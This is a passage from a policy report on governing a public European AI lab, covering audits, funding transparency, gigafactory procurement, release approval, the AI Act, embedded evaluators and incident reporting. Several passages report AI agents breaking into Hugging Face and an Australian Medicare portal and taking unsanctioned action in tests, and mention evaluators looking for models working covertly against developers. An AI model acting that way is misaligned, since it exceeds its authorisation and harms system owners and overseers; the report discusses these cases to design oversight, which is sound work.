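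An EDIC such as EFAI will have auditors chosen under its statutes and its host country's rules. The European Court of Auditors can audit the EU money the lab receives, but not money from companies or computing time funded only by a national government. In its opinion on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, the Court asked that agreements with partnerships and other recipients protect its audit rights. EFAI's founders could write the Court's audit rights into the statutes. They could also let the seven national audit offices inspect the lab together, which would give every parliament the same report on the whole budget.

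### What auditors found at EuroHPC and ITER

EuroHPC's 2024 accounts and the payments underlying them received clean audit opinions. The Commission's auditors found errors in 0.84 per cent of EuroHPC's spending under the EU's previous research programme. The European Court of Auditors' *Errors in EU spending persist while debt burden increases* reports an error rate of 3.6 per cent for the whole EU budget in 2024, though the two auditors used different methods.

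The rest of the Court's findings on EuroHPC are less comfortable:

- **Private money:** Companies and research associations had promised at least €420 million under the previous research programme and had contributed €20 million. Their target for 2021–2027 is €900 million, of which they had reported €2.8 million.
- **Unspent cash:** The surplus grew from €840.7 million to €904.7 million during 2024.
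- **Staff:** Of 39 extra posts that EuroHPC should have filled by the end of 2023, 14 were still vacant a year later.
- **Advances to a supplier:** EuroHPC had paid in advance a supplier that got into financial difficulty, and could lose up to €88.4 million.

The private money is missing mostly because the rules let private members contribute only through one small category of grants. They have no part in buying supercomputers or setting up AI Factories. The Court has raised the problem every year since its report on 2021, and the Council has not fixed it. Science|Business' *Joint undertakings have mixed success in securing private resources* (2024) gave the earlier total as €18.4 million, and it rose by only €1.6 million over the next year.

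The Court also describes how quickly a new political priority can displace older plans. After the Council added AI to its tasks, EuroHPC moved staff to the new work and awarded about €765 million to seven AI Factories in December 2024. It cancelled or postponed several other investments. It committed 22 per cent of its yearly budget for digital infrastructure, down from 89 per cent. Parliament had voted for the overall programme but had no vote on this change.

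ITER is a much larger warning. The EU, the United States, Russia, Japan, China, South Korea and India are building it, and the EU pays about 45 per cent of the construction cost through a joint undertaking called Fusion for Energy. In 2017 the Commission estimated the EU's total cost up to 2035 at €18.2 billion. In its 2024 accounts, Fusion for Energy estimated the cost of meeting all its obligations to the project at €25.8 billion.

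These figures exaggerate the overrun because the earlier one is in 2017 prices and the later one is in 2024 prices. Inflation alone would raise €18.2 billion to roughly €23 billion, and the two estimates do not cover exactly the same things. The delay is clearer. According to Science|Business, assembly is now due to finish in 2035, ten years later than planned, and the project as a whole in 2059 instead of 2042. Auditors have criticised Fusion for Energy for failing to track the legal, technical and financial risks of the new schedule.

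Fusion for Energy nevertheless received clean opinions on its 2024 accounts and payments. Auditors can give such an opinion when the figures are right and the payments lawful, even if the project is ten years late. Members of parliament who see only the opinion could easily mistake it for approval of the project. ITER's partners have also spent so much, and depend so heavily on one another's components, that stopping is now very difficult. An AI lab should therefore set its review dates and the conditions for stopping before it buys most of its machines.

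### Why AI money is hard to trace

The Court examined AI spending more directly in a 2024 special report on the EU's AI ambition. It found that the EU's investment targets were vague and out of date, that the Commission and member states coordinated poorly, and that the gap in AI investment between the EU and the United States had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020. By February 2025 the Commission had moved beyond those targets and was promising to mobilise €200 billion, ten times the annual goal it had set in 2018.

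The Court recommended that the Commission label AI spending consistently across all EU programmes, so that anyone could add it up. The Commission refused, citing cost and administrative burden, and the Council backed the Commission in November 2024.

Warso and Keseru (2026), in *From Frameworks to Factories*, written for the European think tank Open Future, show what followed from that refusal. They listed the EU programmes, joint undertakings and investment funds that pay for AI under the 2021–2027 budget, and reviewed the public and commercial databases that record this funding. They checked each database's coverage, quality, format and update frequency, and tested whether a researcher could download its data in bulk. They left out spending from national budgets.

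How much citizens can learn about EU spending depends on who manages the money. When the Commission pays a grant directly, a public database lists the recipient and the amount. When national authorities choose the projects, the records are scattered across their systems, and the EU collects them only in part. Money that goes through the European Investment Bank is even harder to follow. When the bank lends to small companies through commercial banks, it names the banks but not the companies. Its sister fund, which invests through venture capital firms, names the companies but doesn't disclose how much each received.

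Warso and Keseru also found that official totals mix spending limits, guarantees, private pledges and money already paid. About €150 billion of the promised €200 billion is meant to come from private investors, who had published no details of how they would distribute it. Officials sometimes announce the same funding more than once. In 2018 the Commission planned to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI, and it later presented the same sum, from the same programmes, as a new milestone.

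They conclude that decisions about AI funding are "far less transparent and harder to scrutinize than legislation". Their study gives better support for the claim that funding decisions are hard to scrutinize than for the comparison with legislation, since they did not examine how well people can follow lawmaking. But the comparison is plausible, because a bill has a published text, amendments with names on them and a recorded vote, while a funding decision may appear only as a line in a work programme and a PDF published months later.

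### The AI gigafactories

These procedures apply to much larger sums for the gigafactories. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC invited groups of companies, public bodies and investors to bid to build and run up to seven of them. The EU and member states would provide about €10 billion and private investors another €20 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion was committed.

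Most of the public money for the AI gigafactories is due to come from the EU budget that starts in 2028, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Parliament and the Council had not adopted that budget when bidding opened. They can still refuse the money, but few members will want to once construction has started on seven sites.

The European Commission justifies the plan mainly by saying that a shortage of large-scale computing is holding back European companies and scientists, and that public money will lower the risk enough to attract private investors. It also hopes that steady demand will help European firms design AI chips. An informal call in 2025 produced 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. The Commission takes this as evidence of strong interest, but proposals that are easy to make are weak evidence. Economía Digital's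 *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that no formal bids had arrived, although bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days.

National budget procedures have already slowed the project. EuroHPC first moved the bidding deadline from 12 November to 3 December. It then gave bidders in one part of the call until 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The European AI Forum had warned of this in March in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), noting that some countries had already adopted their 2026 budgets. The twelve-week delay seems short enough to accept so that parliaments can vote.

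The Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, had other objections. It wanted EuroHPC to exclude groups dominated by large cloud companies from outside Europe, and to reserve computing time for European users, with priority for start-ups, smaller firms and researchers. Its members would benefit from both rules, but the exclusion still has merit because a gigafactory controlled by an American cloud company would deepen the dependence that the Commission says it wants to reduce. The Forum also asked for national payments to follow construction milestones. This would protect taxpayers and help finance ministries, because a government that pays in stages loses less if a builder fails.

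#### Who chooses the winners

EuroHPC's governing board selects the winners with help from independent experts and a financial institution. According to guidance EuroHPC published before the call, member states will have no role in evaluation or selection. This is partly for legal reasons, because a payment is less likely to count as state aid if the government did not choose the recipient. But it means a national parliament approves a maximum sum without knowing which project the money will fund. The guidance also includes no point between the funded phases at which anyone could decide not to continue.

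Governments and bidders are not fully separate. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that one bidding group consists of the Spanish and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the software company Multiverse Computing. Spain is also one of the 18 states that will buy computing time from the winners, and it has a seat on the board that approves the result. The German state of Bavaria is leading a bid with no industrial company in charge, according to Lockwood, who tracks supercomputing projects.

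This does not mean Spain has done anything improper, and a government may have good reasons to invest in a site. EU financial rules already forbid officials to act when their impartiality is compromised, including by "political or national affinity". The board should apply this rule strictly, and the representative of any government with a stake in a bid should leave the discussion and not vote. The board should also publish the experts' scores once it has chosen.

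Suppliers create a different conflict of interest. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help bidders get chips (Quartz, 2026). The officials who arranged access to these scarce chips should not also judge whether a bidder relies too much on one of those companies. A lab can reduce the risk by requiring everyone who writes a technical specification to declare their shareholdings, recent jobs and research funding, and by letting auditors check the declarations before it signs the contract.

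### Contributions in kind

Parliaments control cash much better than computing time, which a ministry may be able to lend EFAI without a budget vote. National researchers then have to wait longer to use the machine. A ministry should enter the loan in its budget as spending, at a price certified by an independent expert, and say how many hours it is taking from other users.

Companies' in-kind contributions are easy to overstate. Suppose a chip maker gives a lab hardware that has a list price of €100 million but that large customers normally buy for €70 million. The contribution is worth at most €70 million, and less if the lab would have preferred another supplier's chips.

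Some joint undertakings let companies count their own projects outside the joint undertaking's budget, called "additional activities", towards their contributions. In the joint undertaking for mobile networks, these projects made up €337.3 million, or 93 per cent, of companies' contributions. An outside auditor certifies the costs, but the Court of Auditors does not audit them, and it warns that the projects may contribute less to the programme's goals. A lab should not give companies credit for work they would have done anyway.

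Contributions in kind can also hide the total cost. ITER's partners mostly supply components, each paid for and audited at home, so no single set of accounts covers the whole machine. EFAI could avoid this by publishing one yearly statement that covers cash, staff, hardware and computing time from every source.

### Can auditors judge value for money?

Audits are slow compared with the pace of AI development. The Court's 2024 report compared investment only up to 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. A gigafactory that opens in late 2028 would have its first discharge vote in the spring of 2030. If its chips last four years, as CFG expects, more than a third of their working life would be over by then.

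Hindsight makes the problem worse. Suppose a lab buys computing time in 2027 at €2 an hour and the market price falls to €1 by 2029. An auditor who compares the contract with 2029 prices will call it wasteful, even if it was the best offer available in 2027. Research results are even harder to judge, because a lab can learn a lot from a failed training run or succeed only in reproducing what a company has already published.

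Auditors can fairly judge the decision by what the managers knew at the time. Before any run above, say, 10 million GPU hours, the managers could give the auditors two or three pages setting out its purpose, its expected cost, the alternatives they rejected and the result that would make them stop early. Submitting this in advance would prevent anyone from rewriting the aims afterwards. The auditors could then check whether the managers had compared prices and stopped when they said they would.

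Auditors can also measure waste without understanding the science. If a lab pays €2 an hour for chips that stand idle 30 per cent of the time, each useful hour costs about €2.86. An auditor can read the idle time from the machine's logs every month. To judge the purpose of a run and the choice of method, auditors would need to hire a few engineers who have trained large models and do not work for the lab's suppliers.

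Auditors can also report before a project is finished. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, publishes a yearly assessment of NASA's largest projects, comparing each with its original budget and schedule. A similar report on an AI lab every six months would let parliaments see a growing overrun before they voted on the next instalment of funding.

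## Approving the training and release of powerful models

Audits come too late to stop a dangerous release, so somebody must be able to refuse risky training or releases beforehand. EU law does not require anyone's approval before a developer trains or releases a general-purpose model. If the founders want to require prior approval, they have to write it into the lab's statutes.

### A procedure in six steps

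In the procedure below, an expert board advises the assembly of member governments. A safety authority outside the lab, with its own engineers and budget, can refuse the riskiest steps.

| Step | Who decides | Who advises | Who can veto | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the thresholds | Assembly | Expert board, national testing institutes | Safety authority | Parliaments and the public |
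| Start a large training run | Assembly | Expert board | Safety authority | Parliamentary committees, EU's AI Office |
| Test the model | Safety authority | Testing institutes in several countries | Nobody | Assembly and director |
| Release the model | Assembly | Testers, expert board, governments outside the lab | Safety authority | All of these, 30 days ahead |
| Monitor its use | Director | Outside evaluators | Safety authority can order a pause | Member governments, AI Office |
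| Withdraw it | Director or safety authority, each acting alone | Expert board | Nobody | Users and every affected government |

The founders should fix the thresholds before the first large run, because managers who have already spent €20 million on a model will find reasons to place it just below them. Managers know how much computing power a run will need before it begins, so computing power is a convenient trigger for review. But it is a poor guide to danger, since a small model can be better at finding security holes than a large one, and testers can measure such abilities only once the model exists. The lab should therefore use computing power to choose which projects to review and test results to decide what happens next.

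A threshold of 10 million GPU hours would be close to the one in EU law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and 31 million GPU hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, or roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU hour. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations take about 8 million GPU hours. Newer chips do more operations in an hour, so a limit set in GPU hours would loosen every time the lab bought better hardware. The statutes should therefore set the threshold in operations.

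Biosafety level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses, are a precedent for reviewing a project before it starts. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) takes them as a model for governing a shared AI lab. In many countries, a safety committee reviews an experiment before it begins, and a regulator outside the laboratory decides whether the laboratory may handle the virus. The assembly and the safety authority would divide the work similarly.

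Testing should begin during training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checks on the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some of the most severe risks may come from a company's internal use of a model, often long before release. The lab should therefore treat use by its own staff as the first stage of release and seek approval for it. Access for selected hospitals or researchers, access for everyone and publication of the weights would each need their own approval.

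Withdrawing a released model works well only while the lab runs it on its own computers. The lab can then switch the model off within minutes, but a hospital that relies on it would lose service just as quickly, so the lab should keep an older, safer version ready for such users.

The safety authority's independence depends on who appoints its members. Governments that fund the lab will want a successful launch, and members they choose may want one too. National science academies and audit offices could nominate the members, and parliaments could confirm them for a single term. One or two seats should go to people from countries that do not take part in the lab. The authority could block a release that all seven governments wanted, but it could not order one they opposed. A power only to block releases is easier to reconcile with democracy than letting experts run the lab.

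### CFG's release board and its two frameworks

CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes many of these elements but gives nobody outside the lab a veto. The member governments would appoint independent experts to a Scaling and Deployment Board, and the executive director could not give them orders. The board would recommend whether to scale up a programme or deploy a model more widely, but the governments' representatives would make the significant decisions.

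The lab's Safety and Security Framework would set out in advance what must happen when a model reaches a given capability. For example, Petropoulos and colleagues write that once a model passed a certain level of skill in synthetic biology, the lab might have to monitor its use more closely and protect it better against theft. They would start from the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote for themselves, and they find it telling that the most advanced rules were voluntary and came from industry.

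The Scaling and Deployment Board would help write this framework, share responsibility for applying it every day, and audit how well the lab applied it. Like the Mission Alignment Board, it would be judging its own work. The safety authority or national testing institutes should do the audit instead.

CFG's plan would also give the lab a financial conflict of interest. The lab would publish its less dangerous models, license riskier ones to vetted companies that fund its programmes, and run the most dangerous ones itself for paying users. It would therefore earn money by deciding that a model was safe enough to license. Its director should not be able to count on that income when planning the next year's budget.

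The Mission Alignment Board's Responsible Governance Plan would prepare changes to the lab's governance for cases such as a release with stakes high enough to need additional oversight. A model with extreme military or criminal uses might require stricter staff vetting, security clearances and more centralised control. Petropoulos and colleagues want these measures ready beforehand because the lab would probably have to introduce them under great pressure.

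This is a good idea, but the details could undermine it. In one passage, both the executive director and the governments must approve the plan, which would give the director a veto over new limits on the director's power. In another, only the governments give final approval, and the founders should choose that version. They should also distinguish triggers that add checks from those that centralise control. Added checks can stay until the assembly removes them. Emergency secrecy and centralisation should lapse after, say, six months unless the assembly renews them, since people rarely give up emergency powers voluntarily.

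Somebody must also decide when one of the lab's models has crossed a threshold. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's assessment of the models the company had on 15 July 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If well-informed people can disagree about this, the lab should not be the only judge. The safety authority should be able to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, and the stricter rules should apply while the lab disputes the finding.

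### How the EU AI Act applies

Under the AI Act, a "provider" can be a public authority or agency as well as a company, whether or not it charges for its model. A public lab that releases a general-purpose model in the EU therefore has the same basic duties as a private developer.

The Act exempts models that a lab develops and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. EFAI could rely on these exemptions for experiments that stay inside the lab. It would normally lose them once it supplied a model to start-ups or hospitals, and publishing a model for free can also count as placing it on the market. A model published "for research only" is a harder case, because other people could still use it for something else.

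A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that a model will cross it, which may be before training starts. It must test a model with systemic risk, including by simulating attacks on it, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, even to providers that publish a model's weights, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

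The EU's code of practice for such models was still a draft when Petropoulos and colleagues wrote their plan, and the final version appeared in July 2025. Developers who sign it promise to write a safety framework much like the one CFG proposed, so a public lab could start from the code.

The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a non-profit lab with few sales, the maximum would be €15 million, and much of that would be public money going back to a public budget, so an order to withdraw a model would worry the lab's managers far more than a fine.

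The EU AI Act has no general exemption for treaty organisations. It exempts international organisations in some cases when they use AI to cooperate with the EU on policing and justice, and they would not need this exemption if the Act never applied to them. But a treaty organisation's legal immunity could prevent the Commission from inspecting its premises or collecting a fine. A lab's founders should write the Act's duties into its treaty and waive its immunity for safety inspections.

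### When the funder is also the supervisor

The Commission includes both the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and the officials who promote European AI and manage much of its funding. If EFAI, which the Commission helped start, released a powerful model, the AI Office might have to tell its own superiors that their flagship project was unsafe.

Even if the office's staff were honest, they would know what answer their superiors hoped for and might lean towards it. They might also be too strict, to prove their independence. Outsiders could not easily tell whether either had happened.

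The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power. Its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, and critics thought it usually put promotion first. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate body. EU law now requires member states to keep their nuclear safety regulators functionally separate from organisations that promote nuclear energy.

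Several remedies are possible for AI:

- **Separate teams:** The Commission could forbid anyone who works on funding the lab from taking part in its supervision. This is quick, but both teams would still answer to the same Commission.
- **Outside experts:** The Act already allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It could promise to do so for every large model from a lab it funds, and to publish their conclusions.
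- **No role in releases:** The Commission could give up any vote or veto over the lab's release decisions. It would lose some control over EU money, though it could still refuse future funding.
- **A separate agency:** The EU could move supervision of powerful models out of the Commission. This is the cleanest solution, but it needs new legislation and would probably take years.

The founders can combine the first three before EFAI opens. They would still need their own safety authority, because the AI Office has no legal power to license a model in advance. A separate agency becomes worth creating if the EU funds a lab on the scale CFG proposed.

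Moving supervision to the member states would not solve the problem. Germany's regulator, for example, would be judging a lab that its own government helped to found.

### Outside evaluators at private labs

Two American companies have recently let outside evaluators work inside their offices. One of them, Anthropic, announced in October 2026 that it was giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. A public lab will have much the same problem.

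METR's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo is looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers, and will publish two reports. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is checking how good OpenAI's own tests are. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz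 (2026) says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

The terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| What they may see | About what the company's risk teams see | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
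| What the company may remove from reports | Narrow categories, such as customer data | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What evaluators may say about the limits | Whether a redaction was justified | How redactions affect the conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and how that mattered |

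Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

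Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from unconfirmed rumors, but it also means OpenAI can delay the publication of an embarrassing finding. Apollo may at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

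Anthropic's evaluators have wider access, but readers may still see little of their evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment, the company could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it leaves the public unable to check much of METR's reasoning.

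A public lab should give its evaluators METR's level of access, Apollo's protection for unfavourable findings and Transluce's right to report refused requests. OpenAI agreed to give Transluce's full findings to a safety committee of its foundation's board. A public lab should make a similar commitment but share the findings more widely. The safety authority and security-cleared members of national parliaments could read the unredacted version. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold findings when taxpayers fund the lab, so only security, personal data and a short list of partners' secrets should justify redactions.

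The lab's statutes should give outside evaluators a right of access. In its pilot with Transluce, OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more access and approves which staff it sends. At a public lab, a national security service could screen the evaluators, and the safety authority could settle disputes over access within a week. Parliaments should pay the evaluators through a separate budget line. Transluce protects its independence by taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but donations are an uncertain way to fund permanent supervision.

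Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish its findings. A public lab could follow the banking model more closely by having evaluators report directly to a body that can stop a release.

### Telling governments when something goes wrong

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

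Both judgements make sense. Until somebody told the government, it could not know that the damage was small, or use what OpenAI knew to check whether the intruder had copied patients' records, close the gap or warn other agencies. A duty to notify should therefore depend on what happened, such as unauthorised access to an outside system or suspected theft of weights, and not on the lab's estimate of the harm.

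The AI Act would only partly have helped. Under the code of practice, a provider should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, but the report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities in the EU. The code doesn't guarantee that the Australian government would hear about it.

A public lab's statutes could borrow the EU's timetable for reporting cyberattacks on essential services. The lab would send a warning within 24 hours of having good reason to suspect an incident, a fuller account within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The warning should go to every member government and to any other country whose systems or people the incident may have affected. Member governments need it because their ministers will have to answer for the lab. Governments accepted a similar duty towards their neighbours in a 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, five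 months after the Chernobyl disaster.

A designated officer should send the first warning without asking the director, because the director has an obvious reason to wait for better news. Some warnings will be false alarms, and a confidential channel would limit the embarrassment. The lab should still publish a summary of each confirmed incident within, say, 90 days, so that governments cannot agree to keep incidents secret.

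### One overseer or many

Finland and Norway led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed when Finland published it. Australia's prime minister was among its supporters that September. The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

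The demand for testing is addressed to companies, but governments could hardly exempt their own lab. Finland, Germany and the Netherlands, three of EFAI's founders, were on the original list. In November, Finland, the Netherlands and France, another founder, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada. Its signatories, who include Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, support independent evaluation and promise to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. EFAI's statutes would be a good place for these governments to make their promises binding.

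Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing but doubts the need for a new central institution. He points out that no single organisation runs the internet, and that separate bodies manage its technical standards, addresses and names. After a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet in 1988, security incident response teams formed in many countries, and from 1990 a forum let them share what they learned.

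He wants AI testing to develop in the same way, with institutes in many countries using comparable methods. A researcher in Nairobi may notice a risk in a local language or public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. Governments with their own expertise would also depend less on companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies.

This is a strong argument for having several institutes test a model, but a weaker one for having them share the decision to release it. Internet security teams mostly respond to problems after they appear, and their forum cannot forbid anyone to release a program. If five institutes disagreed about a model, the lab's director could choose the most convenient report. For a public lab, several institutes should test the model and publish their disagreements, and one safety authority should decide whether to allow its release. This doesn't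 require a global overseer, because the lab's founders can give the authority its power.

### The price of delay

Suppose the authority has 30 days to review a large training run and 60 days to review the release. At the growth rate Cottier and colleagues found, the cost of the largest runs rises by about 24 per cent in those 90 days. The delay would handicap a lab trying to keep up with companies, but only modestly compared with the gap in funding between them. The lab could use its chips for smaller projects during the reviews.

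Delaying a release also deprives people of the model's benefits. If those benefits are worth €1 million a day, a 60-day review costs €60 million. For a model whose worst plausible misuse would do €6 billion of damage, the review is worth that cost if it lowers the chance of the misuse by more than one percentage point. If the misuse would do only €60 million of damage, the review would break even only by preventing misuse that was otherwise certain. Nobody knows these probabilities well, but the calculation shows why a lab should thoroughly review the few models that could do the most damage and let most of its work go ahead.

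Each year, EFAI would probably do only two or three training runs of 10 million GPU hours, few enough for a safety authority with a few dozen staff to review. Outside reviews today are slow. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, almost four months after the date it was assessing. That review is useful for public debate but came too late to control a release.

Deadlines would keep the authority from blocking the lab by doing nothing. If the authority misses a deadline, the lab could let a limited group of users access a model that stays on the lab's computers, because the lab can still withdraw it. The lab should not publish the model's weights until the authority explicitly approves.

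The best argument against delaying a release for review is that an equally capable model may already be available to everyone. In that case, a review prevents little harm, and the authority should be able to approve the release within days. But managers will be tempted to claim this about every model, so the authority should first test both the new model and the available one.

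## Deciding what to publish and what to keep secret

If a safety authority blocks the release of a model's weights, citizens have to judge that decision without seeing the model. Most of their information will come from the lab and the authority, which both want the decision to look right.

### When secrecy is justified

Democracies have long faced this problem with police work and defence. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, described it as a dilemma. Some policies fail if the public knows about them, as a police raid would if officers announced it. But citizens cannot judge a secret policy or vote against the people responsible for it. Rahul Sagar argues in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* that elections control a government only if voters and the opposition can get the information they need to assess its performance.

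Officials can soften the dilemma by disclosing a secret later, or by publishing the general policy and hiding the details. Thompson concludes that with either approach, officials still need to justify the secrecy itself in public. For example, a city council can openly debate whether the police may use unmarked cars, so that residents can judge the policy without knowing where the cars are.

Withheld weights meet this standard better than many state secrets do. Suppose EFAI refuses to publish a model's weights because the model can break into hospital networks. The lab can give that reason, describe the tests and name the people who decided without helping an attacker. Citizens can then judge whether the lab behaved well without seeing the weights. A secret interrogation is different because the state hides the conduct that citizens would need to judge.

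Other secrets fail the test. The lab could not justify hiding the existence of a model, because nobody would then know to ask for a justification. It also could not justify hiding a failed safety test to avoid embarrassment, because few parliaments would openly approve a rule that allowed this. The founders should set the rule for withholding weights when they set the safety thresholds, before the first large training run.

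Under Thompson's answer, citizens can debate the rule but cannot check whether the lab applies it honestly. If managers say that publishing a training method would help attackers, only people with access can tell whether this is true or whether a private partner wants to keep the method from its competitors. Someone therefore has to inspect what the lab keeps secret on the public's behalf.

### A default for each kind of information

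The lab should be able to depart from the defaults below, but only if it publishes its reasons.

| Information | Case for openness | Case for secrecy | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Taxpayers can see what they are paying for | Large purchases may reveal what the lab is about to train | Publish all cash and computing time by project each year, but not the dates of future runs |
| Minutes and votes | Parliaments can check what their ministers did | Members may speak less frankly or come under pressure | Publish votes and a summary of the discussion within a month |
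| Reasons for decisions | People can challenge a decision | Details may point attackers to a weakness | Publish reasons for every approval and refusal, with a full version for cleared overseers |
| Test results | Outsiders can check claims about safety | Working attacks help criminals, and leaked questions spoil the test | Publish scores, methods and known flaws, but not attacks or questions |
| Incidents | People affected can protect themselves | Others may exploit a flaw before anyone repairs it | Publish a summary within 90 days and the details after the repair |
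| Training data | Authors and patients can ask whether the lab used their work or records | Data may be personal, or teach a model dangerous biology | Publish the sources and filters, and release data that is lawful and safe to share |
| Code | Researchers can repeat the work and find mistakes | Training methods may help others build dangerous models | Publish test tools and ordinary research code, and review the methods behind the strongest models |
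| Model weights | The public can use what it paid for | Nobody can recall weights or stop users from removing safeguards | Publish weights below the danger threshold, and give staged access to stronger models |

EU law already sets a minimum for what labs must disclose about training data. Under the AI Act, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the market must publish a summary of the content used to train it, even if the model is open-weight.

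A public body can probably disclose most of its tests and incidents. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a useful precedent. In 2026 it published results from simulated cyberattacks and released some of its research software. It also disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Whether to publish votes is more contentious. The philosopher Brian Kogelmann, whose book is the subject of Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, wants legislators to vote by secret ballot, with only the totals published, and to hold much of their debate in private. Nobody can reliably buy or punish a vote they cannot see, which is also why citizens vote in secret. In EFAI's assembly, secret votes would protect Luxembourg against pressure from a larger partner or a company that wanted a training run to go ahead.

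The assembly's members act for their governments, so secret votes would keep parliaments from checking on their ministers. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Access Info Europe* that the Council could not hide which governments had proposed which changes to a draft law. A lab's assembly does not make laws, so the ruling would not bind it, but voters have the same need to know what their government asked for. Secret votes make more sense in the safety authority, whose members should not answer to their home governments. The authority could publish vote totals and the dissenters' reasons without names.

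Competitors as well as citizens will read what EFAI publishes. The American Interest's *The Transparency Paradox* (2015) argues that transparency rules often serve purposes such as letting companies find out what their rivals are doing. A competitor would study EFAI's plans to buy chips more closely than most voters would. This is a reason to delay publishing some details, but hardly a reason to hide what the lab spent last year.

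### Reasons or the whole process?

A lab can publish the reasons for a decision or open up the whole process behind it. Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin, Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam compared the two in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014). Participants read short scenarios about representatives making a decision at a school. In some versions, the representatives met behind closed doors, with or without a careful explanation afterwards. In others, the process was open, and the researchers varied how the representatives behaved. Participants then judged how acceptable the procedure was.

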